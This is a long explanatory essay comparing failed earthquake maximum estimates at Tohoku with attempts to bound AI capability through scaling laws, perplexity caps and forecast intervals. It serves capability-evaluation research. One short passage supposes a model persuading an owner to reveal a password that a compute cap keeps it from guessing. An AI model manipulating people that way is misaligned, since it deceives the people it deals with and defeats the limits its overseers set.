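On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of about magnitude 9 released about 150 times the energy of the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that the committee expected. Its tsunami went over 10-metre sea walls. More than 19,000 people died or went missing. The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had assumed a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the water reached about 14 to 15 metres.

The failed assumption was that different segments of the trench would not break together, but five of them did. The size of an earthquake depends on the area that breaks, how far the two sides slip and the stiffness of the rock, so a longer rupture produces a larger earthquake. Larger ruptures also tend to slip further, and a tsunami's maximum height on land is typically about twice the slip. Underestimating the magnitude therefore led to sea walls that were too low.

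A probabilistic calculation did no better. The government's hazard map gave less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking at level "6-lower" on the Japanese intensity scale, which implies a return period of more than 30,000 years. Such shaking occurred within two years. According to ICOLD, a probabilistic analysis counts earthquakes only up to the maximum credible one on each source. Underestimating that maximum therefore makes both deterministic and probabilistic analyses understate the hazard. Robert Geller concluded in 2011 that Japan should discard the map and the methods behind it. His joint paper with Stein and colleagues made the milder proposal that mapmakers should state their uncertainties and test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere in a region.

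Large dams had a better record than the sea walls. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, with a magnitude of about 8, damaged 1,803 dams and reservoirs, but no dam failed. In August 2010, International Water Power & Dam Construction printed ICOLD's statement that nobody had yet died because an earthquake damaged or destroyed a large storage dam. Seven months later, the Tohoku earthquake broke an 18-metre embankment dam, and eight people died. Martin Wieland (2026), who chaired the ICOLD committee behind the 2010 guidelines, still thinks it is too early to lower the standards, because engineers have observed so few dams in very strong shaking.

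### The evidence available before 2011

The official maximum had a physical theory behind it. In 1980, two seismologists compared the largest known earthquakes at subduction zones. Magnitude 9 seemed to occur only where a plate younger than 80 million years was sinking faster than 50 mm a year. This made sense because a young plate is more buoyant and a fast one should cause more friction, and both should lock the plates together more tightly. The plate off Tohoku is old, so the rule gave a maximum of 8.2 to 8.35 there. Earth Magazine's *Superquakes, supercycles and global earthquake clustering* notes that nobody had really tested the relationship between plate age, speed and earthquake size.

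The pattern came from a short record. Fewer than one magnitude 9 earthquake occurs per decade worldwide, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950. Stein and colleagues illustrate the problem with 10,000 simulated earthquake histories, each half as long as the average gap between earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. In 46% of them, no such earthquake appeared, so someone who took the largest recorded event as the maximum would have set it too low.

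Then in 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the rule allowed about 8. When seismologists redid the comparison with better measurements of plate motion and older earthquakes, the correlation disappeared. The hazard map still did not reflect this finding when the Tohoku earthquake struck several years later.

Evidence also came from Tohoku itself. A 2001 paper described geological traces of a great tsunami in 869. Large tsunamis also struck in 1896 and 1933, and some villages had stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain point. GPS stations showed strain building up between the plates much faster than it would have if they were mostly sliding past each other without earthquakes.

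The table collects estimates for Tohoku, or for subduction zones in general, that Kagan and Jackson list from before the earthquake.

| Basis of the estimate | Year | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Age and speed of the plate | 1980 | 8.2–8.35 |
| Slip budget, subduction zones in general | 1997 | 8.5–8.7 |
| Size of the earthquake of 869 | 2001 | 8.3 |
| Slip budget and statistics, subduction zones in general | 2004 | about 9.6 |
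| Official hazard map | 2005 | about 7.7 |
| Slip budget, Japan | 2008 | 9.0 |

The geological evidence alone would not have produced a high enough maximum. Magnitude 8.3, the estimated size of the 869 earthquake, would have been a better maximum than 7.7, but the 2011 earthquake released about eleven times as much energy as a magnitude 8.3 earthquake.

The slip budget came closest. Plates keep moving, so over many centuries earthquakes have to release whatever strain does not escape quietly. Small earthquakes are numerous but release little of it, and one can calculate how large the biggest must be to account for the rest. With $\dot M$ as the rate at which strain accumulates, the balance is

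$$\dot M = \frac{\alpha_0 M_0^{\beta}\,\beta}{1-\beta}\,M_x^{\,1-\beta}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the yearly number of earthquakes above some modest size $M_0$, $\beta$ describes how quickly the numbers fall as size increases, and $M_x$ is the largest size. (Sizes here are in seismic moment, the product of area, slip and stiffness.) Scientists can estimate everything except $M_x$ and solve for it. In a rough version for Tohoku, earthquakes up to magnitude 8 would account for about 22 mm of slip a year, and earthquakes up to magnitude 9 for about 70 mm. The plates actually converge at 80 to 85 mm a year.

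This is much better than relying on the largest known earthquake, but it is imprecise. With $\beta$ at 2/3, $M_x$ varies with the cube of the strain rate. If the assumed width of the locked zone is wrong by a factor of two, $M_x$ is wrong by a factor of eight, or 0.6 of a magnitude unit. Different assumptions like this explain most of the gap between the 1997 and 2004 figures in the table, and the 1997 figure would also have been too low. Stein and colleagues doubt that anyone could have used the GPS data to forecast how large an earthquake might occur, or how soon.

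Kagan and Jackson also fitted a size distribution directly to the region's earthquakes from 1977 to 2010. Their 95% range for the magnitude beyond which earthquakes become much rarer started at about 8.2 and had no upper end. The record was therefore enough to show that 7.7 was too low, but not to set a maximum. For this reason, they avoid the term "maximum magnitude". They take 10.0 as a rough upper limit for subduction zones, and calculate that an earthquake at least that large might occur somewhere in the world every 475 or 1,750 years, depending on the shape of the distribution's tail.

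### Physical maxima and AI capability

The seismologists and dam engineers above were not writing about AI, and the comparison that follows is an extrapolation from their work.

People could argue sensibly about a maximum earthquake because its size has a measurable physical cause. They could also extend the record back by centuries by looking for traces of old tsunamis. Earthquakes also don't adapt to defences, so a low point in a sea wall has no effect on how a fault ruptures. Filling a reservoir can trigger an earthquake, but the largest known case had a magnitude of 6.3, and engineers allow for it. Even with these advantages, the official maximum magnitude off Tohoku was too low by more than one unit.

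For AI capability, each of these is weaker or missing. Nobody has found a measurable property of a model that limits its ability the way fault area limits the size of an earthquake. The record of frontier models covers a few years, during which developers kept changing the design. The load also adapts, because an attacker who fails with one prompt tries another, and developers train new models on the tasks that earlier ones failed.

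No model can score above 100% on a benchmark, but two models that both reach it may differ greatly in ability. A perfect score sets a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one, because the benchmark contains nothing harder that the model might fail.

A compute budget is more promising, since computation is physical and whoever controls the hardware can cap it. The cap limits how many operations a model can carry out, and so how much it can write or how many guesses it can make. A random password of 12 characters drawn from 94 symbols has about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities. If the budget allows $10^{15}$ guesses, the chance of guessing the password is about 1 in 480 million, however capable the model is. But the model might instead persuade the owner to reveal it, which could take only a few hundred words. Seismologists can convert a slip budget into a magnitude because earthquake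 sizes follow a fairly stable distribution. There is no comparably stable relation between computation and the ability to cause harm, and a better algorithm can do more with the same computation. A compute cap therefore gives a usable bound mainly on tasks that have no shortcut, such as guessing a random password.

The best human performance, like the largest earthquake on record, shows that a level is possible but gives no reason to think it is the maximum. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving. Human performance is an upper bound for machines only where people have already reached a logical limit, as in noughts and crosses, where nobody can force a win against perfect play. Human performance can still help set a capability threshold, since the harm that skilled people have caused shows how much ability is enough to cause it.

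The assumption about separate segments has a close parallel in AI testing, where evaluators often divide a dangerous task into stages and test each one. Suppose a cyberattack has five stages and a model completes each in 20% of attempts. If success at each stage is independent of the others, the model completes the whole attack in 0.032% of attempts. If success at all five depends on the same underlying skill, the figure could be as high as 20%, or 625 times greater. The stage results are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to use the lower figure as a bound needs evidence from attempts at the whole task.

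## The Chinchilla scaling law and the width of its error bars

Developers who want to bound the capability of a model before training it rely mainly on scaling laws, which they fit to small training runs and extrapolate to a large one. A scaling law resembles the regression that seismologists use to estimate an earthquake's magnitude from the length of a fault. Both are fitted to past cases and give central estimates, but seismologists can mostly apply theirs to faults of familiar length, whereas a scaling law is most useful for training runs larger than any in the data.

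The best-known example, the Chinchilla scaling law, dates from 2022, and developers have since changed their models and training methods. It is still instructive because other researchers recovered its data and recalculated its error bars.

### The 2022 fit

A DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). The team wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. One of its three methods was to fit the formula

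$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $L$ is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. At a loss of 1.88, that probability is typically about 15%. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The term with $A$ and $\alpha$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size. $A$ sets the size of this extra loss, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for limited data.

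The team's estimates were $E = 1.6934$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.3392$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.2849$. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the size term by $2^{-0.3392}$, or about 0.79, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

The main practical finding was that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The team applied it to a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla, which it trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In an earlier scaling law, published in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing model size in proportion to the 0.73 power of compute, whereas the Chinchilla exponent is 0.50. With a thousand times more compute, the recommended model would be 155 times larger under Kaplan's exponent and 32 times larger under Chinchilla's. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of this disagreement to Kaplan's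 team leaving one group of parameters out of its count and working with small models.

### The 2024 replication

DeepMind never released the results of the individual runs, but it published a chart with one dot for each model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, converted the chart to a vector format, which stores the position and colour of every dot as numbers. The position gave the model's size and training compute, and the colour gave its loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01.

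They recovered 245 runs. Five of these used very few tokens for the size of the model, and the formula could not match their losses, so the main refit uses the other 240. The table compares the 2022 parameters with refits that include and exclude those five runs, with standard errors after the ± sign. The last three rows give each version's predicted loss for a small model, Chinchilla and a very large model.

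| | 2022 fit | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 ± 0.03 | 1.89 ± 0.04 |
| $A$ | 406 | 482 ± 125 | 463 ± 145 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 ± 0.02 | 0.345 ± 0.02 |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 ± 1,293 | 12,530 ± 61,650 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 ± 0.02 | 0.452 ± 0.05 |
| Loss at $N=10^9$, $D=2\times10^{10}$ | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss at $N=7\times10^{10}$, $D=1.4\times10^{12}$ | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
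| Loss at $N=10^{12}$, $D=2\times10^{13}$ | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

For the largest model, the 2022 fit gives a loss of 1.6934 + 0.0346 + 0.0667, or 1.79 (1.80 with the paper's rounded parameters). The main refit gives 1.8172 + 0.0323 + 0.0284, or 1.88. All three versions give the same loss to two decimal places for a model in the middle of the data, but they differ for one that takes a million times as much compute.

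The difference of 0.08 is substantial, because under the 2022 fit a run with about a fiftieth of the compute would already reach 1.88. The 2022 prediction of 1.79 is also below the refit's floor of 1.82, so if the refit is right, no model of this kind could reach it, however large. The floor is therefore the closest thing in the formula to an upper bound on capability. It rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, and to 1.89 when they restored five data points they had left out.

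The published intervals did not show this. For the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute, the DeepMind team reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455, probably from fewer than 500 runs. The refit has a standard error of 0.018 for the same exponent, which makes its 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a team would need 2,500 times the refit's 240 runs, or 600,000, to narrow it 50-fold.

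The cause was that the fitting software stopped too early. Its optimizer adjusts the parameters step by step until a further step would barely improve the fit. The DeepMind team had set it to minimize the average misfit per run instead of the sum, which made every measured improvement hundreds of times smaller.

The same error made the intervals narrow. The team had estimated them by bootstrapping: drawing a new set of runs at random from the old one (with repeats), refitting the formula, and recording how much the answer changed. Because the optimizer hardly moved from its starting point, every refit gave almost the same answer. A lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed this explanation after the replication appeared. The confirmation matters because Shape of Code's blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the data for their replication.

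The paper also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13%.

The advice to developers still holds. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods, and the refit brought the figure back to about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the guidance holds under various changes to the analysis. But the ratio is less certain than its wide use suggests. For training runs of $10^{26}$ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

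### Why fitted intervals are usually too narrow

Correcting the software doesn't make the intervals trustworthy, because several other sources of error usually remain outside them.

A developer who trains the same model twice, with different random starting values and a different data order, gets two slightly different losses. Every point in the datasets examined in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) comes from a single run. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reanalysed a public dataset in which 18 of the 232 combinations of model size and data had repeat runs. The repeats' losses typically differed by 0.027, about a third of the gap between 1.79 and 1.88, but in three cases they differed by 0.17 to 0.36. With one run per point, an analyst can't tell whether a deviation is due to chance or to a real bend in the curve.

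Developers can train small models repeatedly to measure how much the loss varies between runs, and this variation may be predictable. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats each trained network as one draw from a large family, and finds that the variance of the loss follows a scaling law much as the mean does. A developer could then extrapolate the spread along with the average.

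The choice of formula is another source of error, since an interval for $\alpha$ or $E$ is calculated on the assumption that the formula has the right shape. Bryant and Liu point out that the Chinchilla formula can't represent overfitting, in which a model too large for its data memorizes the data and predicts new text worse. The formula also makes no distinction between new and repeated text. They compared several formulas on seven large runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as any of the 400 runs in the fit. The Chinchilla formula overestimated the loss, so the large models predicted text better than forecast. An error in this direction is dangerous for someone who wants to keep capability below a limit, and it appeared after only a modest extrapolation.

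Researchers also make many smaller choices when fitting a scaling law. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found differences in formulas, training set-ups and fitting methods that can lead to substantially different conclusions. Many of the papers left out details needed to repeat the work.

Even with the formula and the data fixed, very different curves can fit equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. They extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. For each dataset, they compared the compute required to reach the same loss on the highest and lowest curves. The ratio ranged from 14 to 146 across the datasets.

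Part of this range arises because the standard procedure doesn't find the best possible fit; its misfit was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimization would not remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit and still differed 75-fold in compute. They have developed an algorithm that is mathematically guaranteed to compute the full range of predictions from near-best fits. For now it is practical for formulas with three parameters, but too slow for the five-parameter Chinchilla formula at the precision required.

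The Chinchilla table shows how such ambiguity arises. Between the two refits, $B$ rises sixfold and $\beta$ rises by 0.09, but these changes almost cancel for the small model. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) calls this a flat direction, meaning that several parameters can change together with hardly any effect on the fit. An optimizer that starts from a different point can therefore reach very different parameter values, which give different predictions for new runs.

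Finally, many published intervals don't measure the uncertainty a cautious developer would want to know about. A bootstrap gives a kind of confidence interval for the fitted curve, and Bryant and Liu explain that it therefore understates the uncertainty about a new run. With more runs, the interval keeps shrinking even if the curve has the wrong shape. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) computes its 95% intervals by resampling the test cases 10,000 times while holding the fitted laws fixed, so they account for even less of the uncertainty. The paper accurately describes them as a measure of sensitivity to the choice of test cases, but a reader who took them for the uncertainty of a forecast would be far too confident.

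### How the error grows with distance

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe how an error in the exponent spreads. Suppose that the loss above the floor falls as a power of some resource, such as data or compute, and that the fitted curve is exactly right at the largest pilot run. If the estimated exponent is too high by $\delta$, then at $r$ times that scale the true loss above the floor exceeds the forecast by a factor of

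$$r^{\delta} = e^{\delta \ln r}$$

Every further tenfold increase in scale therefore multiplies the error by the same factor. The two values of $\delta$ in the table match the standard errors of $\beta$ in the two refits.

| Distance beyond the largest pilot run | $\delta = 0.02$ | $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5% | 12% |
| 1,000 times | 15% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 times | 32% | 100% |

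These percentages apply to the loss above the floor, which shrinks with scale. For the trillion-parameter model, the 2022 fit puts that loss at 0.10, and 15% of it is 0.015. The uncertainty in the floor doesn't shrink with scale. Its standard error in the main refit is 0.03, twice as large, and for very large models it is the main source of uncertainty in the forecast.

Zhao and Ren add that errors in the floor, the amplitude and the exponent are linked, because a lower floor with a slower decline can fit the same pilot runs. The Chinchilla fits follow this pattern. The 2022 fit has a floor 0.124 lower than the main refit's, but its other two terms are together 0.041 larger for the trillion-parameter model, which leaves the gap of 0.083.

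The error is much larger when expressed in compute. To halve the loss above the floor, a developer needs $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute, where $\alpha$ is now the exponent for compute. This is about 100 times as much if $\alpha$ is 0.15, about 210 times if it is 0.13, and about 60 times if it is 0.17. A developer who expected to reach a worrying level of loss at 210 times the present compute might reach it at 60 times.

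### Remedies and their measured coverage

Researchers have recently tried to forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single curve. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Some fell smoothly, some changed slope abruptly, and some rose for a while before falling again. Given the early part of a real curve, the network produces a probability distribution for the rest. On image recognition curves, its average error was 0.028 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.041 for the best conventional formula.

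Lee and colleagues judged the uncertainty estimates by log-likelihood, which is high when a method gives a high probability to what actually happened. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it doesn't measure how often outcomes fall outside a stated limit. They also consider a sudden change of slope too hard to foresee when a curve has been falling steadily, so they left such cases out of the network's artificial training data. This makes typical forecasts sharper, but it also means that the network's range makes little allowance for an unexpected acceleration, the event a safety margin most needs to cover.

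*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did measure coverage. Its network predicts several quantiles of a model's score on particular tasks, including the 10th and 90th percentiles. The band between those two should contain 80% of outcomes, and it contained 77.6%. This is a good result, but if the misses were split evenly between the two sides, about 11% of outcomes were above the top of the band.

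The forecasts were also fairly short. Hu and colleagues trained the network on runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters and tested it on models with up to 12 billion. In each test, the network was given the first fifth of a training run and predicted the rest, so no forecast extended beyond five times the compute already spent. Good coverage over that range doesn't show that a similar band would hold at 300 times that compute.

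*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more traditional statistical approach, which explains a model's scores on many benchmarks through a few hidden abilities. Nearly all of its 95% prediction intervals contained the observed score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, were wide. The width came mainly from variation among models rather than uncertainty about the fit, so more data would not narrow the intervals much.

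Conformal prediction uses a method's past errors to set the width of its future intervals, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose a forecaster has made 99 predictions and ranked the errors from smallest to largest. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th, so the forecaster can use the 95th error as a limit with 95% coverage. This works only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that it could have come at any point in the sequence.

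The largest training run in history doesn't meet this condition, because its developer deliberately made it larger than the rest. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that conformal intervals don't guarantee coverage outside the range of the calibration data. Their guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so an interval with 90% coverage overall could have much lower coverage for the most capable models.

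Bryant and Liu reduce the problem by calibrating on extrapolations. They sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the 40% that used the least, predict all the others and record the errors. Then they raise the cut-off by five percentage points at a time, until it passes 85%, and build a 90% band from the collected errors. Because the band is based on actual errors in predicting larger runs from smaller ones, it is far more relevant than a bootstrap. But the method predicts the highest-compute runs repeatedly, so the errors are not independent. It also can't include errors from extrapolating further than the span of the data. If the curve bends just beyond the largest run, none of the recorded errors will reflect it.

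### From loss to a task score

Nobody fears a low loss in itself. A developer has to convert it into the ability that matters, such as how often a model can break into a computer system. A common choice is a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that rises from failure to success as the loss falls. Leaving out adjustments for guessing, it is

$$S(L) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_{1/2})}}$$

where $S$ is the share of tasks that the model completes, $L_{1/2}$ is the loss at which it completes half of them, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

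The three Chinchilla fits predict losses of 1.79, 1.88 and 1.94 for the trillion-parameter model. On an invented hacking test with $k = 20$ and $L_{1/2} = 1.84$, those losses correspond to scores of 73%, 31% and 12%. If the developer's capability threshold were 50%, the model would be well above it under the 2022 fit and well below it under both refits. Near the middle of this curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the score by about five percentage points.

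Far from the middle, the same error hardly matters. If $L_{1/2}$ were 1.60, the first two predictions would give scores of 2.2% and 0.4%. But a developer may not know where the middle is, because pilot models that nearly always fail provide almost no evidence about the loss at which larger ones will start to succeed. The billion-parameter model in the table, for example, has a loss of 2.53 and would pass the original test about once in a million attempts.

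Real tasks often don't follow a logistic curve. As models grow, some scores improve steadily, some level off and some get worse. Citing 2025 work by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, Hu and colleagues conclude that no single family of formulas seems to capture all these patterns. They tested logistic curves on 66 tasks using the true future loss, which a real forecast wouldn't have, so the only error came from converting loss into a score. That error averaged 3.56 percentage points and was about four times as high for new families of models as for new runs of familiar ones.

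The scores of these small models varied little, so an error of 3.56 points is larger than it sounds. Hu and colleagues therefore compared the logistic curve with a crude method that always predicted the average score from the training data. The curve cut the crude method's error by more than half on only one of the ten benchmarks or groups of benchmarks they reported. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the curve's error was 3.57 points and the crude method's was 3.87, so knowing the exact loss was almost no help.

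One reason is that an average discards information. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is better at predicting ordinary prose and the other at code. Hu and colleagues' network, which cut the average error to 1.99 points, used the loss on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. Most of the improvement came from the earlier scores and the more flexible method, and about a tenth came from the token-level losses. When they replaced the token-level losses with average losses, the network's forecasts were no better than those from earlier scores alone.

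### A cap on perplexity

In late November 2026 the link between loss and capability became a policy question. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that leading AI companies agree on limits to AI development, using perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI systems may become, and to require safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

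Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures in support. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. More recent models are below 0.8, the range where Pachocki says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge. These figures are not comparable with the Chinchilla losses, because average loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained a reliable gauge of raw capability, while benchmarks have gone out of date within months.

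A cap on perplexity avoids one of the main weaknesses of scaling laws, the need to extrapolate from small models, because a developer can measure loss during training and stop at the limit. But setting the limit still requires knowing what a model can do at each level of loss. OpenAI's figures show that loss and capability have been correlated across one company's models. Those models also differed in other ways, so the figures can't show how capable a model could become if its loss stayed fixed.

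A model could become more capable with little or no change in its average loss. Suppose that 1% of the test text concerns software vulnerabilities, and that extra training lowers the loss on this part by 0.5. The average falls by only 0.005, a sixteenth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and slightly worse performance on other text would cancel that drop. Tools and additional computation at the time of use can also raise a model's scores without changing its weights or its measured loss.

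Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, can also increase capability without lowering the loss, because it trains the model to complete tasks rather than predict text.

Companies that agreed to a cap would have a reason to put more effort into whatever it didn't measure, which would make the past relationship between loss and capability less reliable. A perplexity limit could still trigger closer testing, since a model that crosses it is probably more capable than its predecessors. But a model that doesn't cross it could also be more capable, so the cap alone doesn't set an upper bound on capability.

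## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores, 2021 to 2025

A developer who uses a scaling law has to convert the predicted loss into a task score. People who forecast AI progress usually predict the score directly. Since 2021, the organisers of several contests and surveys have asked forecasters for ranges or whole probability distributions, not just a best guess. A forecaster's 95th percentile is an upper bound on a future model's score with a stated probability. If the forecaster is well calibrated, only one result in twenty should exceed it. Many of the target dates have passed, so one can count how many results exceeded these bounds.

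### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Some 60 to 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The other two test vision. Something Something v2 uses short videos, and the robust version of CIFAR-10 uses small pictures altered to fool the system. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per participant for each benchmark and year.

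| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Place in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | inside, above the forecast |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 70.4% | 66.6% | inside, below the forecast |

The forecasts were furthest off on the MATH benchmark. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. A system almost reached 52% in 2022. Steinhardt had thought even these forecasts surprisingly high.

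The new record came from a paper on a model called Minerva, which appeared on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had appeared a day later, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A verdict that depends on a single day calls for caution, but the upper tail of the forecast should have allowed for a paper like this one and did not.

Hypermind's software may have made the ranges too narrow, because it limited the standard deviation forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He later guessed that without it, there was perhaps a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval. He hadn't reached the limit on MATH, and he thought the result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt also paid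 about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, who could enter any distribution they liked. The MATH score in June 2022 was already at about their 75th percentile for 2026.

Forecasts were generally more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt registered his in July 2022. By June 2023, the MATH score had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. On Hypermind, the MATH score fell within the forecasters' range, but the MMLU score was far above it. A month before the Hypermind forecasts closed, Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

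*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from this contest that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress. The first-year evidence about the experts is thin, consisting mostly of Steinhardt's own expectations and his informal conversations with colleagues.

The scores also depended on the contest's rules. Shortly after the 2023 deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for GPT-4 with a tool for running code, but the rules excluded calculators. The paper that set the 69.6% record also reported a technique that added about 10 points, but that gain didn't count because the technique used prohibited training data. So even a forecaster who had correctly bounded the official score would not have bounded what the models could do with better tools.

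### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in the relevant subjects and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting mainly geopolitical events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

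| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' first-round forecasts for MATH were lower still. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, largely because they hadn't foreseen Minerva. The record passed 55% by June 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts substantially in the final round.

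The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution about new technology therefore can't explain their AI forecasts.

### Counting exceedances

If a forecaster's 95th percentiles are correct and the questions are independent, the number of exceedances $X$ among $n$ questions follows a binomial distribution:

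$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\;0.95^{\,n-j}$$

Two of the four benchmark scores that Hypermind forecast for 2022 were above the top of the 90% interval, taken here as the 95th percentile. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the outcomes independent, the expected number would be 0.2 and the chance of two or more would be 1.4%, so by this test the upper tails were too short.

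The tournament results are more mixed. If each probability in the table is read as the chance of a result at least that good, only the Olympiad gold was beyond the superforecasters' 95th percentile. A calibrated forecaster would have at least one such result in four questions 19% of the time, so this alone is not concerning. But three of the four results were beyond the superforecasters' 90th percentile, and the chance of that is 0.4%. All four results were above the experts' medians, but only one was beyond their 90th percentile and none were beyond their 95th, which is consistent with well-calibrated upper percentiles.

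These percentages all assume independence, but benchmark scores are far from independent. For example, GPT-4 raised the records on both MATH and MMLU in the same year. In the extreme case where four benchmarks always exceeded their 95th percentiles together, the chance of two or more exceedances would be 5% instead of 1.4%.

A less extreme case shows the same effect. Suppose a forecaster gives correct 95th percentiles for twenty benchmarks. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance of four or more exceedances is 1.6%. Now suppose that in one year out of ten a new method raises scores on every benchmark, and each score then has a 41% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile, compared with 1% in an ordinary year. The average is still 5%, so the forecaster is still calibrated, but the chance of four or more exceedances is now about 10%. A year with many exceedances is therefore weaker evidence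 against a forecaster than the binomial formula implies. A year with few exceedances is also weak evidence in the forecaster's favour, since most years would have few even if the 95th percentiles were much too low.

Calibration is harder to judge from a small number of questions. If a forecaster's stated 95th percentiles are really 85th percentiles, there is still about a 50% chance that none of the results on four independent questions will exceed them. Judging calibration reliably requires results from many separate years and kinds of task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with a running record of how well each type of forecaster is calibrated.

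### Forecasts that were closer or too high

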